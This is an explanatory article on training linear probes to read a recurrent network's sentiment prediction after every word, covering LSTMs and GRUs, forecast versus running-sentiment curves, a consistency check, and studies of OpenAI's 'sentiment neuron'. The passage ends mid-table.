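# Tracking a recurrent network's prediction word by word with classifier probes

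## What is a hidden state, and what does it mean to read it after every word?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a machine-learning model that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. In text, the items are usually words, and the hidden state holds the information the network has kept from the words so far. Recurrent networks were widely used for machine translation, speech recognition and text classification before transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, displaced them.

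Sentiment classification has served as a simple test bed for understanding recurrent networks. The network reads a review and, after the last word, outputs a probability that the review is positive. Training usually evaluates only that final output. But the network has a hidden state after every word, and a second, much smaller classifier, called a probe, can turn each state into a number. These numbers form a curve that shows how positive the review looks after each word.

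### From words to states

A network works on numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a vector. The vectors can come from a fixed table such as word2vec, or the network can learn them along with everything else. Write x_t for the vector of the t-th word and h_t for the hidden state after it. The network then computes

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

starting, as a rule, from a state of all zeros. The function F has the same weights at word 3 as at word 300.

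The simplest version of F goes back to Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, who fed a network's hidden pattern back into it as a memory. Written out, this simple recurrent network is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

The matrix W converts the new word into a positive or negative amount to add to each entry of the state, the matrix U does the same for the previous state, and b is a constant vector. The tanh function then maps each entry to a value between -1 and 1.

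A weakness of the hidden state is that a word's effect can fade, as a toy case with a single entry shows. Let U be 1 and b be 0, and let "delicious" contribute 0.5 while neutral words contribute nothing. After "delicious" the state is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. It falls to 0.43 after one neutral word, 0.41 after two, and about 0.23 after twenty, which is half its original value, although the text contains no criticism.

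Gated networks get around this by multiplying as well as adding. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales another vector entry by entry. The network computes each gate afresh at every step from the current word and the previous state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates. The reset gate can suppress parts of the old state while the network computes a candidate for the new one. The update gate z then sets the new state to (1 - z) times the old state plus z times the candidate. Where z is close to 0, the current word barely changes the old value.

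The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector alongside h_t, the cell state c_t. A forget gate scales the old cell state, an input gate scales the new material added to it, and an output gate scales how much of the result shows up in h_t. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) explain in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* that the addition also helps training, because error signals can travel back through a sum over many steps without fading, at least until a forget gate cuts them off. In their own LSTMs, they found cells whose forget gates stayed almost fully open nearly all the time, so these cells added up what came in.

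### Why look at the state

In a network that runs in one direction, the state is a bottleneck. In a 175-word review, the fifth word can affect the state at word 175 only through h_5 through h_174. If two different openings leave the network in exactly the same state, it will process any continuation identically after either one, because the state retains nothing that distinguishes them.

Early work found evidence that the hidden state retains useful history. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained an Elman network on strings from a small artificial grammar and grouped its hidden patterns by similarity. The patterns encoded information about the whole path of symbols so far, to the extent that it helped predict the next one.

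How the bottleneck argument applies depends on the network's design. For an LSTM, it holds for h_t and c_t together, because a closed output gate can keep information out of h_t that appears there ten words later. A probe on h_t alone could miss that information. If the network stacks several recurrent layers, the states of all the layers count. A bidirectional network also processes the text from right to left, so its combined vector at word 5 already depends on word 50 and doesn't represent only the text so far. Some classifiers don't rely on the last state alone. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) uses as a comparison model an LSTM that averages the outputs from every step before classifying, so each word's state directly affects the prediction.

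### Readout, probe and probe curve

The readout is the network's own output layer. For a yes-or-no question such as sentiment it computes a single number, the logit:

s_t = w·h_t + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of the state, and b is now a single number. The function 1/(1 + e^(-s)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50 percent, a positive logit means "probably positive" and a negative one "probably negative". The states with logit 0 form a flat boundary through the space of possible states. The logit's sign shows which side of the boundary the current state is on, and its size is proportional to the state's distance from the boundary.

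Training for sentiment normally applies this formula only at the last word. We can also apply it at any earlier word, because every h_t has the same length, but the result may not mean the same thing at word 4 as at word 175.

A probe can have the same form, but it has its own weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. Researchers freeze a network that has been trained on some task, run it over a set of texts, and store its internal vectors. They then train a second classifier to predict some property from those vectors, and score it on labelled data. The property can differ from the one the network learned to predict, so a probe on a sentiment network might predict parts of speech. A good score means that the property can be recovered from the state, but it does not show whether the network uses that property.

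The probe curve is the sequence of outputs, one per word, from either the readout or a separate probe. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a sentiment network the sentence "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful". Made-up values for that sentence show what a curve consists of:

| Word | I | love | the | food | though | the | staff | is | not | helpful |
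|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | -0.4 | -0.2 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The 0.71 under "though" is a rating of everything read so far, "I love the food, though". The change in the logit, here a drop of 0.8, is closer to the effect of the word itself. If the network starts from a zero state, these changes add up to the final logit minus the constant b. The same word can produce a different change in another sentence, because the change also depends on the state before the word. Ming and colleagues saw this in a real network, a GRU with 50 entries in its state. They compared the sentence with its reversal, "The staff is not helpful, though I love the food", and found that "though" changed a group of entries associated with negative words much more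 when the praise came first.

### The reviews

Most work on sentiment curves uses three datasets. One, IMDB, has 50,000 film reviews, split evenly between training and testing and between positive and negative. Its compilers labelled reviews scoring 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those scoring 7 or more as positive, and left out the rest. No film appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising the names of actors or characters doesn't help a model at test time.

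The Yelp set, mostly reviews of restaurants and other businesses, is much larger. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of it from the company's 2015 data challenge. One keeps the five star ratings, with 650,000 reviews for training and 50,000 for testing. The other has only two labels, with 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. For the two-label version, they describe one and two stars as negative and "3 and 4" as positive but don't mention five-star reviews, which may be a slip. Results on "Yelp" do not always refer to the same texts, because other researchers select the reviews differently. Ming and colleagues, for example, dropped the three-star reviews and kept 20,000 short ones.

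The Stanford Sentiment Treebank consists of 11,855 single sentences from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, split each sentence into its grammatical phrases and had three people rate each of the 215,154 phrases on a slider. They then reduced the ratings to five classes, from very negative to very positive. These ratings are only a partial answer key for a word-by-word curve, because the curve needs ratings of openings such as "I love the food, though the", and an opening cut off at an arbitrary word is often not a grammatical phrase.

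How much do these tasks demand of a network? Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several kinds of recurrent network on all three collections and compared them with a bag-of-words model, a classifier that adds up one weight per word and ignores word order. These are some of their test accuracies:

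| | Bag of words | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network trained, and on the other datasets the gated networks led by at most two and a half points. Socher and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that a few strong words like "awesome" can reveal much of the sentiment of a long document. So we would expect even a network that did little more than tally positive and negative words to produce a curve that climbs at "awesome" and falls at "awful".

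### Where probing came from

Several researchers began training classifiers on networks' internal vectors at about the same time. Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden states of a recurrent translation system. Unlike older translation systems, it had no grammar explicitly built in, and they wanted to know how much it had learned anyway.

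The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the model, so that the probes would not alter it. Their models were image classifiers, and they compared probes across layers. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, probe error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block of layers. The model receives no new input between layers, so the drop shows that the network transforms the image into a form that a linear classifier can use. When a recurrent network reads a sentence, each step also brings a new word. A probe's results can therefore change because of the new word, because the network has reworked the information it already had, or both.

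In *Diagnostic classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) froze a GRU that had learned to solve arithmetic expressions spelled out in words. They then trained classifiers to predict, from the hidden state at every step, the values the network would need if it followed a particular procedure. They chose linear classifiers because a diagnostic classifier should read out what is already in the hidden state rather than compute the answer itself.

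They had turned to classifiers because they had learned little from looking at the network directly. Other researchers had made some striking finds that way. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high on each new line and decayed until the line ended, in effect counting its length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool for this kind of inspection. The user marks a stretch of text, and the tool finds the entries of the state whose values stay above a chosen threshold there. It then searches a large body of text for other passages where the same entries are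 active together. The team found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

Most entries are harder to interpret. Ming and colleagues report that nearly every word changes almost every entry of the state, and that a single entry may respond strongly to a set of words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every entry of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a positive and a negative review, and called the result "inscrutable". The state might well encode sentiment across hundreds of entries, but no one would find it by checking them one at a time.

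A linear probe deals with this by weighting all the entries at once. Watching a single entry is the special case where the weight vector w has only one non-zero number. However, a probe requires someone to choose the property beforehand and supply labels for it, while a person scrolling through coloured text can discover a line-length counter that nobody had thought to look for.

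## How is a word-by-word probe trained, and what do its numbers mean?

The labels used to train a probe determine what its word-by-word outputs measure. After the words "This movie is not", one probe might output 0.30 and another 0.50, and both could be correct. The first could be predicting the finished review's verdict, while the second could be rating the opinion expressed so far, with 0.50 meaning that the review hasn't expressed one yet.

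### Fitting the probe

To train a word-by-word probe, researchers run labelled film reviews through a frozen recurrent network that can already classify them, and store its hidden state after every word. IMDB reviews average 241 words (Dai and Le, 2015, *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*), so 25,000 reviews yield about six million states.

The probe is usually a logistic regression, a classifier of the same form as the readout. Fitting it means finding the w and b that minimise a loss. For a probe that uses the state after every word, with the whole review's label each time, the loss is

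L(w, b) = -(1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t [ y_i log p_{i,t} + (1 - y_i) log(1 - p_{i,t}) ] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of reviews, T_i is the number of words in review i, and p_{i,t} is the probe's output after word t of that review. The label y_i is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. An output of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the review is positive and 2.30 if it is negative. During fitting, each state h shifts the weights w by an amount proportional to (y - p)h. A state from a positive review therefore moves the weights in its own direction, by a factor of 0.4 if the output is 0.6 but only 0.01 if it is 0.99.

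Dividing by T_i gives every review the same total weight. Otherwise, the longest IMDB review, at 2,526 words, would count about ten times as much as an average one. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) averages the loss within each text in this way.

The last step is to score the probe on reviews that were not used to fit it. On IMDB, random guessing scores 50 percent. Belinkov notes that the score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the original network and the data used to train it, so the score never reflects the hidden state alone.

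On a curve plotted in logits, values of -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The same step in logits changes the probability less near the extremes. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds 3.

### Five ways to produce a curve

| Design | What the researcher fits it on | Meaning of the value after "This movie is not" |
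|---|---|---|
| The network's own readout | Nothing new | The network's output if the review ended here |
| Probe on final states, applied earlier | The last state of each review, with the review's label | How far this state resembles the end of a positive review |
| One probe for all positions | Every state, with the review's label | A forecast of the verdict |
| A separate probe for each position | The state after word 4 of each review, with the review's label | A forecast of the verdict, with weights specific to word 4 |
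| Probe on prefix labels | States with a label for the text so far | The sentiment expressed so far |

If the network runs in one direction and classifies from its last state, the readout's value at each word is exactly the output the network would give if the review stopped there. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, read a GRU this way on short test reviews such as "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." But hardly any real review stops after "This movie is not", so the network got little direct training to produce a sensible output there.

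Some networks have no sentiment readout to reuse. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted logistic regression on the network's state at the end of each labelled text. One of the state's 4,096 entries carried almost all the sentiment information. A threshold on that entry alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for the full state. When they followed the entry through individual reviews, they described it as an "online estimate of the local sentiment", meaning that it tracked the sentiment of the current passage rather than giving a forecast or a running total. Because the regression was fitted only on final states, its accuracy there didn't guarantee that values from the middle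 of a review would be either a forecast or a running total.

Fitting one probe on all positions fixes that. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this for grammar, using an LSTM that predicts the next word. They labelled every state in a sentence with the number of its main verb, singular or plural, even though the first states came before the subject had appeared. Such labels may look wrong for the early words, but they are what makes the probe a forecaster. Suppose that many reviews pass through the same state and a share q of them turn out positive. If the probe outputs p there, its average loss is

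-q log p - (1 - q) log(1 - p)

and this is smallest when p = q. So the best output is the proportion of positive reviews among those that reach the state. A linear probe can only approximate that proportion, because it has one set of weights for all states.

Early labels can do harm if the network itself is still learning. Dai and Le trained LSTMs to predict a text's label at every word, with weights that rose from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. The error of their best IMDB model rose from 7.24 to 9.17 percent, and a plain LSTM's error on a collection of newsgroup emails rose from 18.0 to 71.6 percent. If the network is frozen, early labels can only make the probe worse.

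A separate probe for each position can use different weights at word 4 and word 100. This matters if the way the network stores the information changes along the text, and Giulianelli and colleagues found evidence that it does. However, probes for later positions have less training data, because fewer texts are long enough to reach them. Maystre and colleagues report that half of the IMDB reviews are shorter than about 221 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only a tenth are longer than 584. A probe for position 584 would be trained on roughly 2,500 of the 25,000 training reviews, all of them long.

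Maystre and colleagues compared close relatives of three of these designs on IMDB. They retrained a whole transformer with 125 million parameters each time, so the results are only a rough guide to probes on frozen recurrent networks. The table gives accuracy in predicting the label of the whole review:

| Trained on | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Whole review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last position only | 56.6% | 68.4% | 94.7% |
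| One length at a time, with a separate model for each | 59.8% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| All positions, with the review's label | 63.5% | 74.7% | 94.4% |

The models were almost equally accurate on whole reviews, but after four tokens the one trained only on last positions was seven points behind. The gap was much larger on news articles with four possible topics, at 54.4 against 80.0 percent. High accuracy at the end of a text is therefore weak evidence that the early part of a curve is reliable. The separate models were mostly less accurate than the shared one, but on newsgroup posts cut to 16 tokens they were more accurate, at 47.3 against 40.1 percent.

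### A forecast or the sentiment so far?

Suppose that 30 percent of the reviews that open with "This movie is not" are positive. A good forecast after "not" is then 0.30, or a logit of -0.85. This forecast takes into account what reviewers tend to write next. Someone rating only those four words would probably call them neutral, which corresponds to 0.50, or a logit of 0. The forecast and the rating can differ widely in ordinary sentences too. "I really wanted to love this film" contains no criticism, but most readers will guess that the review is negative.

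Training a probe for the sentiment so far requires a target after every word, and such targets are easiest to get in artificial tasks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language in which each word has a value from -2 to 2, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. They trained networks to output the running total, so "good" adds 1 and "not good" subtracts 1. Because "not" has no value of its own, the correct total doesn't change until a word like "good" arrives. A curve that drops at "not" would therefore be wrong about the running total, although a forecast of the final total might well drop there.

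Arithmetic also supplies a correct answer at every step, once a procedure for working out the sum has been chosen. Different procedures produce different intermediate values, so Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) had to choose one before they could give their probes these targets in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*.

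For real reviews, people have to supply the labels. Radford and colleagues report that the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 76,961 phrase labels for 6,920 sentences. An opening such as "This movie is not" has no label, because it isn't a grammatical phrase. Qian, Huang and colleagues considered phrase labels too expensive for practical use and replaced them with rules in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification* (2016). Their network learns from sentence labels, and an extra term in the loss penalises it if its prediction changes much at a word that carries no sentiment. This makes the curves smoother, but the smoothness can't count as a discovery about the network because it comes partly from the researchers' rule.

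### The consistency check

If a curve is meant to be a forecast, we can test whether it is calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if, among all the places where it outputs 0.60, about 60 percent of the reviews turn out positive. Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so a probe that always outputs 0.50 is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is therefore worth reporting only alongside accuracy.

A stronger test looks at successive values. Let Y = 1 mean that the review is positive, and let p_t be the probability of this given the full text so far. Then

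p_t = P(Y = 1 | x_1, ..., x_t)

= Σ_v P(next word is v | x_1, ..., x_t) · P(Y = 1 | x_1, ..., x_t, v)

= E[ p_{t+1} | x_1, ..., x_t ]

The sum runs over every possible next word v, including the end of the review. The second line splits the probability by what comes next, and in the third line, the expected next value equals the present one. Maystre and colleagues call this temporal consistency.

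For example, let the forecast after "This movie is" be 0.60. Let "not" come next with probability 0.1 and lower the forecast to 0.30. The other continuations must then average m, where

0.60 = 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × m

which gives m = 0.633. The 30-point fall at "not" comes with an average rise of 3.3 points at everything else. So a slight rise at a bland word like "a" need not mean that the word is positive. It may only mean that "not" failed to appear.

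The equality holds for probabilities but generally not for logits. If a forecast of 0.90 moves to 0.82 or 0.98 with equal chance, the average forecast is still 0.90, but the logit rises from 2.20 to an average of 2.70.

A researcher can run this check without listing every continuation by collecting the places in held-out reviews where the curve is near 0.60, or where the latest word is "but", and averaging the next change. If the curve is a true forecast of the full review's sentiment, each average should be close to zero. If the curve tends to fall after 0.90, its high values were too high. A curve of the sentiment so far doesn't have to meet this condition. If reviewers tend to praise first and complain later, it will fall predictably and still be correct.

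In a recurrent network, a probe's current value may not equal its expected next value, because the probe has access only to the network's state and not to the full text. Suppose half of all reviews open with "I loved it", and 90 percent of those are positive, while the other half open with "I hated it", and 10 percent of those are positive. Suppose also that the next word, whatever it is, puts the network in a state that no longer depends on the opening. The best forecast from that state is 0.50, so after "I loved it" the curve is certain to fall from 0.90 to 0.50. The equality fails even though each value is calibrated and is the best possible forecast from its own state.

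Real networks lose information less drastically than the one in the example. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that information faded quickly along most directions of the state. It lasted for about 100 words along two directions and about 1,000 words along one, while the average review was about 175 words long. If a probe relies on the fast-fading directions, its output could drift back towards 0.50 after a strong word, much as in the example. So a failed check can mean that the probe is badly fitted or that the state has lost information. Checking calibration at each position helps to distinguish the two, because forecasts can still be calibrated when the state has lost information.

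Maystre and colleagues also use the equality for training. Their model learns to match a blend of the final label and its own predictions from slightly later in the text. The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods. The final label is a noisy target at the fourth word of a review because so much of the text is still to come. On IMDB, the change raised accuracy from 63.5 to 64.7 percent after four tokens and from 94.4 to 94.9 percent on whole reviews.

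less of a gain for a probe on a frozen recurrent network, because a forgetful state supplies misleading targets. In the example above, the probe would learn to output something closer to 0.50 after "I loved it", where the right answer is 0.90.

### Splits, positions and penalties

All the states from a review must go into the same set, either training or test. Neighbouring states in a review are often nearly identical and always share its label, so a random split over words puts close copies of the training states into the test set. The probe can then score well by matching test states to reviews it was trained on. Six million IMDB states have only 25,000 independent labels between them, so error bars should be based on the number of reviews. It is also safer to fit and test the probe on reviews that the network never trained on. Dai and Le could easily train LSTMs to classify their training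 reviews perfectly, and the classes may be far easier to separate in states from such reviews than in states from new ones.

Accuracy should be reported by word position, because an average over all words mixes easy late positions with nearly hopeless early ones. A word's effect may also depend on its position. In the GRU of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, a word's effect on the readout started large and took around 50 words to settle at its lasting value, so every reading overweights the most recent words. When they added 50 blank tokens to the end of each review to let the effects settle, test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, or about 20 reviews. The overweighting therefore hardly affects the final classifications, though it might affect the shape of a word-by-word curve.

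For an LSTM, the probe can also be trained on either h_t or c_t. Giulianelli and colleagues found that this choice made little difference in their network. On sentences where the network chose the right verb form, probes on the upper layer averaged 90 percent with h_t and 91 percent with c_t. The choice of layer mattered much more, as probes on the lower layer averaged 74 and 76 percent. These figures are for grammatical number, and sentiment could behave differently. The entries of c_t also have no fixed upper limit, and Radford and colleagues passed them through tanh before fitting.

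If the training states separate perfectly and the penalty strength λ is zero, the weights can grow without limit and push every probability towards 0 or 1. If λ is too large, the outputs stay close to 0.50. A researcher should therefore choose λ on a third set of reviews and check calibration afterwards. A squared penalty tends to spread weight over entries that carry similar information, while a penalty on absolute values, known as L1, sets many weights to exactly zero. Radford and colleagues used L1 because it worked better with few labels. An L1 probe with a single large weight doesn't prove that the other entries lack the information, so their direct comparison of one entry with all 4,096 is more convincing. Control tasks are designed to measure how much the probe has learned by itself, which even a well-chosen penalty doesn't show.

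### Bidirectional networks

A bidirectional network can make a probe's word-by-word curve misleading without causing an obvious error, because the network's combined state at each word also depends on later words. For example, a probe applied after "This movie is not" may be using the words "bad at all" that follow. Unusually high accuracy at the first word is a good warning sign.

In a bidirectional network with one layer, using only the forward half keeps later words from affecting the prediction. This doesn't work when bidirectional layers are stacked, because the second layer's forward pass takes in the first layer's combined states, which already depend on later words. Some networks run only backwards, so their curves have to be read from the end of the sentence. Qian and colleagues used one because words like "not" usually modify what comes after them.

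In *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) describe a remedy, which is to give the network one word, then two, then three, and recompute the backward pass each time. For a 175-word review, this takes 15,400 backward steps instead of 175. They found that bidirectional models kept most of their quality when run this way, though their partial outputs could change as more words arrived. Cutting training sentences off at random points helped the models handle unfinished text, but this requires retraining, so the resulting curve describes the retrained network rather than the original.

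## What do the curves look like on real movie reviews?

The best-known sentiment curves come from the network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews without sentiment labels. It reads one byte at a time, usually one character in English text. It is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character changes how the previous state feeds into the gates. The entries of its state are also called units. One pass through the reviews, about 38 billion bytes, took a month on four graphics processors.

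Such a network probably tracks sentiment because doing so helps it predict what comes next. After "I bought this for my son and he", the word "loves" is much more likely in a happy review than in an angry one. Radford and colleagues call it an open question why sentiment ends up in a single unit, but they suggest that the gates may play a part. Gates act on each entry separately, so a quantity may be easier to preserve over a long text if it is stored in a single entry.

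### How the penalty exposed one unit

Radford and colleagues fitted their probe on the final cell state with an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ|w_j| to the loss, where w_j is the weight on unit j. A toy case shows why this can single out one unit. Suppose unit A ends at 1 after positive reviews and at -1 after negative ones, while unit B ends at 0.5 and -0.5. The probe needs a logit of 2 for positive reviews, and it can get there in several ways:

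| Weight on A | Weight on B | Logit | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | Squared penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The squared penalty favours using both units. The L1 penalty favours using A alone, so B gets a weight of zero even though it also separates the reviews perfectly.

The L1 penalty's advantage with few labels is what we would expect if most units in the real network were irrelevant to sentiment. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about the same work, reports that the fitted probe used surprisingly few units and that one unit was highly predictive by itself. At the end of IMDB reviews, this unit's values formed two well-separated humps, one for each label. A threshold between the humps misclassified only about 145 more of the 25,000 test reviews than the probe on all 4,096 units did.

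On the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the probe on the full state reached 91.8 percent accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI, the probe matched the ensemble with 232 labelled examples, while the ensemble had used 6,920.

Accuracy was harder to improve on Yelp reviews. With all the training labels, the probe reached 95.22 percent, behind the 95.64 percent of a linear classifier using the 500,000 most frequent words and short phrases. The probe's accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled reviews grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest several causes, including the switch from reviews of products to reviews of businesses and the limits of a linear probe. They also suspect that a network reading one character at a time relies mostly on the last few sentences of a long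 review.

Rakesh Chada (2017), in the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, tested the released network on Yelp and classified 93.67 percent of reviews correctly using only the sign of the unit. The misclassified reviews were not generally longer than the others. This is only weak evidence against the last explanation, because many long reviews repeat their verdict at the end.

### The coloured reviews

Radford and colleagues coloured the text of six IMDB reviews by the unit's value, with green for positive and red for negative. They drew the six at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so these probably show larger swings than a typical review. In one, the writer calls Sean Connery one of the all-time greats, then calls the plot ridiculous and the film a waste of time. In another, about a musical, the writer praises the cast, complains that one actress is "horribly miscast", and ends by recommending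 the film.

Texts like these help show whether a curve tracks local sentiment or forecasts the verdict. An estimate of local sentiment should be high during the praise for Connery and low during the complaints about the plot. A good forecast of the verdict would move less at the praise, because liking the star is weak evidence of liking this film.

Strong words such as "best" and "horrendous" cause especially large shifts, as OpenAI points out, but the unit's value also changes a lot at points that carry no sentiment themselves. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence. Chada saw the same pattern on Yelp, where the largest updates typically came at full stops, perhaps because a sentence's sentiment can still change until it ends. Crediting each change to the character directly above it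 would make the full stop look like the most negative part of the sentence.

Chada's examples also include failures. In one review, the unit stayed positive through a sarcastic opening, turned negative at the plain complaints that followed, and rose again when the reviewer praised a different restaurant. The last rise matches the sentiment of that passage but not the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant under review. In another case, the unit stayed positive throughout despite clear complaints, and Chada could not explain why.

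### Steering the text

A unit's value can follow sentiment closely without affecting what the network does. To test whether the sentiment unit had an effect, Radford and colleagues held it at a fixed value while the network generated reviews one character at a time.

Samples generated with the unit held positive included "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." One generated with the unit held negative included "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, as another negative sample began with "Great little item" before describing the trouble of fitting it to a crib. Radford and colleagues think this may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

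Chada gave the network the misleading opening "I can't" while holding the sentiment unit positive, and it produced "I can't wait to try the other flavors". When Chada held a different unit, number 801, at -1, the network produced "This is the greatest movie ever!" This single sample is only weak evidence that other units are also connected with sentiment. All of this evidence consists of sample texts rather than counts, so it supports the claim that the sentiment unit influences the output but doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

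### What happens without the unit?

The unit appeared again when NVIDIA retrained the same design and released the code as *sentiment discovery*. According to the documentation, the unit's values are sometimes high for positive text and sometimes high for negative text. Either direction works, since a probe can flip the sign of the weight. In NVIDIA's example on the Stanford treebank, the L1 probe kept 107 units and scored 91.27 percent, while the top unit alone scored 86.71 percent. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) reports cutting the training time from a month to hours. Its retrained networks of the original size scored between 90.2 and 91.5 percent on the treebank and between 91.7 and 92.5 percent on IMDB.

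Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much depends on the one unit. Using the original network's released weights, they fitted one probe on all the units, one on everything except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone. These are the test accuracies, including two sets of short reviews, one from Rotten Tomatoes and one of Amazon products:

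| Units available to the probe | Stanford treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, the probe lost at most 0.7 points. On the treebank it gained 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the unit "appears to hinder performance" there. That conclusion is too strong, because a gain of 0.11 points amounts to about two sentences.

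They also fitted 1,000 probes on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these beat the sentiment unit alone. Only about one random set in 40 would contain the sentiment unit, so the other units must carry a good deal of sentiment information. As with A in the toy case, the penalty picks out the sentiment unit because it supplies the signal with the least weight, and the weights reveal little about how many weaker sources there are. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) warns that the accuracy of a probe on selected units depends on the probe as well as on the selection.

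Donnelly and Roegiest go further and say that the unit does not contain "all or most" of the knowledge needed. Their table makes "most" doubtful, because the unit alone comes within a point of the full state on IMDB and within about three points elsewhere. The unit is nearly sufficient for classifying long reviews, but a probe doesn't need it.

This experiment can't tell us whether the network can also do without the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the probe's input. The network still used the unit while reading, and other units could have picked up its information. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes a more direct test for grammar, which fixes one unit at a time to zero inside a running LSTM. Removing certain units this way made the network worse at handling singular and plural. The steering samples also come from a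 running network, so they are compatible with Donnelly and Roegiest's results. A unit can influence the output even when other units carry much of the same information.

The sentiment unit gives one of several possible word-by-word curves. A probe on the other 4,095 units is about as accurate at the end of a review, but its curve could have a different shape in the middle, which final accuracy wouldn't reveal. Sentiment need not belong to one unit in transformers either. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes several neurons in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that write to a shared sentiment direction.

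### The last state and the average state

Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted probes on the average of the states over the whole text. For a linear probe, this has a simple meaning:

w·(1/T) Σ_t h_t + b = (1/T) Σ_t (w·h_t + b)

The probe's logit for the average state equals the average height of its logit curve, while the usual probe classifies by the curve's final value. On the treebank's short sentences, the final value was more accurate, at 91.76 percent against 88.03 for the average. On IMDB, the average was slightly more accurate, at 92.82 percent against 92.28, and a probe that received both reached 93.86. So the middle of a long review's curve seems to hold some information that is missing from the end.

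They then added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review, whatever its label:

| Added to the end | Treebank, last state | Treebank, average state | IMDB, last state | IMDB, average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.76% | 88.03% | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| One positive word | 52.17% | 89.13% | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| One negative word | 72.16% | 89.02% | 90.69% | 92.91% |
| Ten positive words | | | 50.30% | 89.73% |
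| Ten negative words | | | 53.17% | 92.68% |

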